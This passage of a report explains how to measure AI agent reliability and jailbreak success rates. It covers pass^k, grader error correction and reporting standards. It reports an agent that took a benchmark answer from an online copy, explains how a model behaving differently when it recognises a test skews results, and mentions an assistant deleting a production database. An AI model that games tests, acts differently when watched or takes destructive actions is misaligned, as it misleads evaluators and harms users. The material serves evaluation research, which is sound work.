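| Prediction of failures in use | Score several agents before release, then audit a random sample of their real work | It predicts failure rates better than pass@1 does |

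Most published evidence on repeatability concerns averages. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on production work, ran its best configuration three times and got an overall score with a margin of ±1.83 points. It concludes that its rankings are reproducible, but rerunning one configuration can't establish that. *Claw-Eval*'s average scores on its general tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between trials. Three trials give three average scores but only one pass^3 score, so testing whether pass^3 is repeatable takes at least six trials. An evaluator with 20 runs per task, as in ThinkingBox-Bench, can split them into two sets of ten and compare the two pass^k scores without new runs.

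An evaluator can test the metrics by planting instability. Suppose an agent always succeeds, and the evaluator changes 10% of its successes to failures at random. Its pass^8 should be 0.9^8 = 0.43 and its outcome consistency 0.64. If the evaluator instead marks every trial as a failure on a fixed 10% of the tasks, accuracy is still 90%, but pass^8 should be 0.90 and outcome consistency 1. This check would have caught the error in the preprint of the Princeton study, where the formula gave every task with mixed results the same score.

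*Claw-Eval* ran a partial version of this check by making calls to its simulated services fail at random. As the fault rate rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 stayed nearly flat while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points, so pass^3 does detect this kind of instability. The benchmark's conclusion that faults damage consistency more than ability is less well supported, because a general drop in a strong agent's success rate would also leave pass@3 nearly flat. For example, if the chance of success fell from 95% to 85% on every task, pass@3 would stay above 99% and pass^3 would fall by 24 points.

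How much pass^k adds to accuracy depends on how close the models' average scores are. Among *Claw-Eval*'s 14 models, average score and pass^3 have a correlation of about 0.98, or 0.97 without the weakest model. These models differ so much in ability that pass^3 adds little to the average score. It adds much more when the averages are close, as they were for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on the business tasks. When models differ in accuracy, outcome consistency fails the check of whether a metric adds information beyond accuracy, because accuracy sets a lower bound on it.

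*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. This rule would reject some real gains. For example, if an agent's chance of success rose from 50% to 90% on every task, the correlation would be zero both before and after, because every task is equally hard for the agent.

A ranking can change even when the metric is sound. One model can be better at pass^2 and another at pass^20, and a metric that hid this would be less useful. Rankings are a concern when they change as k moves from 8 to 9, or when the evaluator draws another sample of similar tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents vary with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It recommends splitting the variance in scores to see whether one agent is better in general or only on certain tasks.

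Rankings by pass^k have not carried over reliably between kinds of work, so a pass^k score is best treated as a result for one kind of work. *Claw-Eval* reports that GPT-5.4 was third on general tasks and first on tasks with images and video, but its lead there was a single task out of 101. The evidence from two other models is firmer. On general tasks, MiMo V2 Omni had a pass^3 of 52.2% and Kimi K2.5 had 36.6%, but in conversations with a simulated client, MiMo V2 Omni had 15.8% and Kimi K2.5 had 39.5%. The order of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-sol also reversed between business tasks and programming.

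The most important check is whether a metric predicts failures in use, and the main studies of these metrics do not establish this. Rabanser and colleagues begin with real incidents, such as an assistant that deleted a production database, but their experiments compare agents on two benchmarks. *Claw-Eval* uses simulated services and users. A company could check this by scoring an agent on several types of request before release, then having staff review a random sample of completed cases of each type. The sample has to be random because customers don't report every failure. If pass^k ranks the request types by their real failure rates no better than pass@1 does, the extra runs have not helped predict which types fail most often in use.

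### When two attack success rates measure the same thing

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support their conclusions. They say a comparison is fair only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example of the first problem comes from an earlier paper that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack appends a computed string of characters to the request. It succeeded on 31% of requests when the researchers scored a single response to each final prompt. The other attack varies the model's sampling settings. It succeeded on 89%, but the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. The two figures don't show which attack is better, because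 extra attempts alone can raise the success rate. If every response had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 98% of requests would produce at least one harmful response in 392 attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. They also took another set of requests and, without using any attack, sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 2. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that had supplied those requests, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% with a similar number of attempts. The graders were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but a new attack should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

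*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives another case where a ranking changed with the number of attempts. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, and the science-fiction attack succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the science-fiction attack 66%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

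The requests used in a test may not be harmful, in which case a high "attack success rate" partly measures ordinary helpfulness. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

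Even with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a grader can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on both models truly succeed half the time, and the grader is right on 80% of responses from each. Its errors fall differently, though:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes the grader recognises (s) | 76% | 90% |
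| Failed attacks it counts as successes (f) | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Something similar has happened in practice. Researchers in another study found that their graders often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and seldom made that mistake with other models. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and evaluators need its error rates for each model and each attack. They can then correct a single-attempt rate by solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

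true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

This gives 50% for both models. Estimating s and f requires human labels for a sample of all responses, including those the grader did not flag. The correction is of little use when successes are rare. If f is about 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, a small error in f is larger than the true rate, so reading the flagged responses works better.

### Models that recognise a test

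An evaluation can pass every technical check and still mislead if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a case from a test that required agents to reproduce the results of published code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, found the answer to a task in an online copy of the benchmark, acknowledged that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents, and took the answer without reproducing the result. An agent that can look up the answer will succeed in every run, so this shortcut raises pass^k as well as the average.

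The case does not show that recognising a test makes a model steadier or safer, but a simple calculation shows how much that would matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 2% when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of test runs. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

The violation rate is about four times higher in real use, where there is no test to recognise. The evaluator would expect a 62% chance of 100 runs without a violation based on the test result, but the real chance would be 13%. More test runs would only narrow the error bars around the wrong figure.

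One way to look for this effect is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, then compare its behaviour in runs with and without such remarks. The comparison should be within each task, because tasks that look artificial may also be easier. This method can miss many cases, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

A more direct method is to make realism another variation within a task family. The evaluator writes two versions of a task with the same correct action, one obviously artificial and one built from real requests and records, and runs each many times. If the model breaks the rules more often in the realistic version, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs of one version, the ordinary test probably understates the risk. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both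 versions as tests.

Some precautions prevent shortcuts but don't stop the agent from recognising a test. *Claw-Eval* adds its grading files only after the agent has finished and keeps a private set of tasks that agents can't find online, but the agent can still notice that the services and customers are simulated. Auditing real work is the safeguard that doesn't depend on disguising the test, since it compares the test result directly with what the agent does outside tests.

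## Reporting a stability result

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two published SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model, tested with different scaffolds. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not decide which score to cite. Stability results need even more detail than average scores, because they also depend on the number of runs, the choice of k and the estimator.

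### What another team needs to know

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on |
| Scaffold and environment | Version, full prompt, tools, stopping rule, fingerprint of the environment |
| Tasks | Number, source, how the evaluator chose them, which ones the evaluator dropped and why |
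| Runs | n, k, the estimator, how server errors count, total cost |
| Variation | What differed between trials, such as wording or injected faults |
| Attacker | Method, access, attempts per request, whether it learns from failures |
| Grader | Version, and error rates in both directions from human checks |
| Results | Success count for each task; shares that always, sometimes and never succeed; intervals and what they cover |

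Dates matter because a provider can point a model's name at a newer version without notice. Similarly, a developer can reuse a software image's version tag after changing the contents, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for a digest, which is a hash of the contents.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they do this on the test tasks, the reported score partly reflects that tuning. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to make these adjustments on separate tasks and to record the settings they tried and rejected.

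The success counts for individual tasks are especially useful because a reader can use them to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to n, or to make a paired comparison with another model. An evaluator can publish the counts even if the tasks must stay secret.

### A model report

An imaginary insurer might report a test of its customer assistant like this:

> We tested version 2.3 of our assistant from 2 to 6 November 2026, at temperature 1 and medium reasoning effort, with the safeguards our customers get. We drew 200 tasks at random from last year's customer requests and dropped none. The assistant attempted each task 20 times, starting from a freshly reset database. The first message was always the same, but a simulated customer worded its later replies freely. A program compared the final database with the correct one, and staff agreed with all 300 of the verdicts they checked. We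 counted server errors as failures. The 4,000 trials cost $520. The prompt, tool list, software digests and success counts are in the attached files. In the attack test, a program made 100 attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, which we drew at random from our security team's list. It reworded the request at random each time and did not adapt to earlier failures. Staff read every response that the grader flagged and confirmed 200 successful attacks. They also read 300 unflagged responses and found no successes.

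| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 76.5% | 71.9% to 81.1% |
| pass@8, by counting | 89.8% | 85.6% to 93.9% |
| pass^8, by counting | 52.3% | 46.1% to 58.5% |
| Tasks that succeeded in all 20 trials | 45% | 38% to 52% |
| Tasks that succeeded in some trials | 45% | 38% to 52% |
| Tasks that succeeded in no trials | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| Attack success, 1 attempt | 2.0% | 0.7% to 3.3% |
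| Attack success, 10 attempts | 9.4% | 4.9% to 13.9% |
| Attack success, 100 attempts | 25% | 18% to 34% |

> The intervals apply to similar requests as well as the ones we tested. The results do not show how the assistant handles a reworded first message or an attacker who learns from failures. Even a task that succeeded 20 times could fail up to 14% of the time.

In the attached counts, which are tidier than real ones would be, 90 tasks succeeded 20 times, 40 succeeded 18 times, 30 succeeded 14 times, 20 succeeded 6 times and 20 never succeeded. A reader who needs pass^4 instead of pass^8 can calculate it from these counts, which give 60.8%.

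### A poor report of the same data

The insurer's marketing department might describe the same test differently:

> Our new assistant solves 99.7% of customer requests, up from 75% for the previous version. It handles half of all requests perfectly every time, and it blocks 98% of attacks.

Suppose the 75% is the previous version's pass@1 on the same tasks. Each figure then comes from real data, but every claim is misleading.

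| Claim | Fault | What the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Solves 99.7% of requests | Leaves out the 20 tasks that never succeeded, then counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts works | 76.5% of single attempts succeed |
| Up from 75% | Compares the new version's pass@8 with the old version's pass@1 | A rise of 1.5 points |
| Half of all requests, every time | Uses the reduced set of 180 tasks and omits the number of trials | 45% of tasks succeeded in all 20 trials |
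| Blocks 98% of attacks | Omits the number of attempts | An attacker with 100 attempts breaks 25% of requests |

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the first fault silent subsetting. They note that evaluators often test only part of a benchmark because running all of it would cost too much, which is reasonable if the evaluators disclose it. Dropping tasks because the model failed them is worse, since it directly raises the score.

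The marketing version also leaves out the model version, the settings, the grader and the intervals. The 1.5-point rise is small compared with the interval on the new version's score, so the insurer would need a paired comparison to show that the new version is better on similar requests.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, has two relevant documents with different status. AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026, describes voluntary practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks, and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July.

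The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 suggests reporting results for individual items alongside totals, and encourages evaluators to release transcripts and qualify their claims. But it treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the team behind the reliability study, calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement and for reports to include each task's variance between runs.

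That requirement makes sense for any report that claims an agent is reliable, but a report that only compares average performance would usually gain more from extra tasks.

NIST's *New Report* is a summary of AI 800-3, a finished report on statistical models from February 2026. The summary distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The insurer's pass@1 has a margin of about 0.8 points as a measure of benchmark accuracy and 4.6 points as a measure of generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report has to specify which one its intervals describe.

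NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a model's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance p of a right answer to question i follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + d(i)

where a is the model's ability, d(i) is how easy the question is, and the values of d(i) follow a bell curve. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, this approach gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, so NIST wants evaluators to disclose them. The insurer should check the bell-curve assumption in particular, since more than half its tasks either always or never succeeded.

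These models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple data tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent for the tables.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, check automated graders against people, and document the provider, sampling settings, number of trials and how the trials were combined. Its examples of ways to combine trials include pass@k, majority vote and averaging, but not pass^k. It does not cover adversarial testing, and it refers readers elsewhere for agents. For attack results, evaluators can use Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions for a fair comparison, which are that the quantities are comparable and the measurements are accurate.

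### What published results leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks; without it, applying a result to other tasks is harder to justify. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about developers' own reports.

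Agent benchmarks have similar gaps. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), the papers that introduced SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld reported results without formal confidence intervals, in a field where runs are often expensive. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that most papers on agents calculate pass@1 from one run per task, which cannot measure consistency.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four older, non-agent papers averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the test environment by a digest. One person scored all the papers in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain, but readers can easily check whether a paper gives a cost or a digest.

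Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

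These figures describe a database assembled from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions. A setting that appears in a paper but never reached the database could count as missing, so the true gap may be smaller. The gap still matters when comparing scores. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, Reuel and colleagues found that the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the differences.

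Leaderboards and developers that publish stability results report different measures. The main table of Princeton University's tracker gives each agent's accuracy and twelve reliability metrics, but no intervals, pass^k or task shares. Microsoft's business benchmark gives pass@20 and the number of tasks each model solved in all 20 runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how attack success varies with the number of attempts, but gives only an average refusal rate for malicious coding requests.

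Princeton's tracker also lists its corrections, which is good practice. Its team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through an input file and through copies of the benchmark online, and that some file paths contained the benchmark's name. They fixed these problems in the final version. Without that list, a reader might attribute differences between old and new scores to the agents rather than to the changes in the test.

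### One score or a profile of several

A single score is easy to rank, track over time and write into a contract. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use or produce evaluations. All the policy specialists among them wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results.

A score fixed in advance also prevents developers from choosing their best metric afterwards. If a developer compares two equally good agents on twelve independent metrics, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level.

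The case for a profile is that an average can hide the differences that matter most to a user. Two neighbouring agents in Princeton's tracker have the same overall reliability:

| Measure | Tenth-ranked agent | Eleventh-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 27.6% | 46.7% |
| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
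| Tasks without a rule violation | 84% | 97% |

The tenth agent broke a rule on 16% of tasks and the eleventh on 3%, but the overall score excludes safety. Their order also depends on how the score's three parts are weighted. If consistency counted for half the score and the other two parts for a quarter each, the tenth agent would lead 0.76 to 0.75. If predictability counted for half instead, the eleventh would lead 0.76 to 0.72.

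Although the three parts have equal weights, the ranking depends mainly on predictability, which tends to rise with accuracy. Across the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15.

Rabanser and colleagues publish an overall score but advise users to examine the metrics most relevant to them. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures. An overall score is reasonable for following a field, but anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs the results for the individual metrics. Evaluators can limit selective reporting by naming the main metric before the test and publishing the others regardless of the results.

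### Setting a threshold for use

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents whose work a person approves from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan describe agents that assist people as getting a reliability "discount" because somebody reviews their output.

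A simple calculation shows how large the discount can be. Let f be the chance that a run fails, B the value of the staff time that a run saves, and L the further cost of a failure that takes effect. Without review, using the agent saves money if

f < B / L

Now suppose a reviewer costs R per run and catches a share v of the failures, which staff then redo. The condition becomes

f < (B − R) / (vB + (1 − v)L)

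The table assumes that a run saves $4, a review costs $1 and reviewers catch 90% of failures. It also shows how many failure-free runs would establish each limit with 95% confidence.

| Cost of a failure | Highest failure rate without review | Clean runs needed | Highest failure rate with review | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% | 149 | 13% | 23 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 14,978 | 1 in 670 | 2,000 |

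Review loosens the limit by a factor of six or seven here, but the benefit depends heavily on how many failures reviewers catch. A company can measure this by mixing known errors into the work its reviewers check.

The insurer's assistant fails in 23.5% of trials, so at $200 per failure, using it would lose money even with review. The insurer could instead delegate only the 90 kinds of request that the assistant handled correctly in all 20 trials. The insurer would need new trials to justify this, because some of those perfect results are probably due to luck. If the assistant passed two new trials of each kind, the 180 successes would put its average failure rate on those requests below 1.7%, which meets the 2% limit for use without review.

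Average harm is a poor guide when one failure could be catastrophic. In its response on agent security, Princeton University suggests that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Demonstrating the higher rate would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the test could need repeating after any update to the model. In such settings, restricting the agent's permissions or making its actions reversible may reduce risk more than further testing, because both limit the harm a failure can do.
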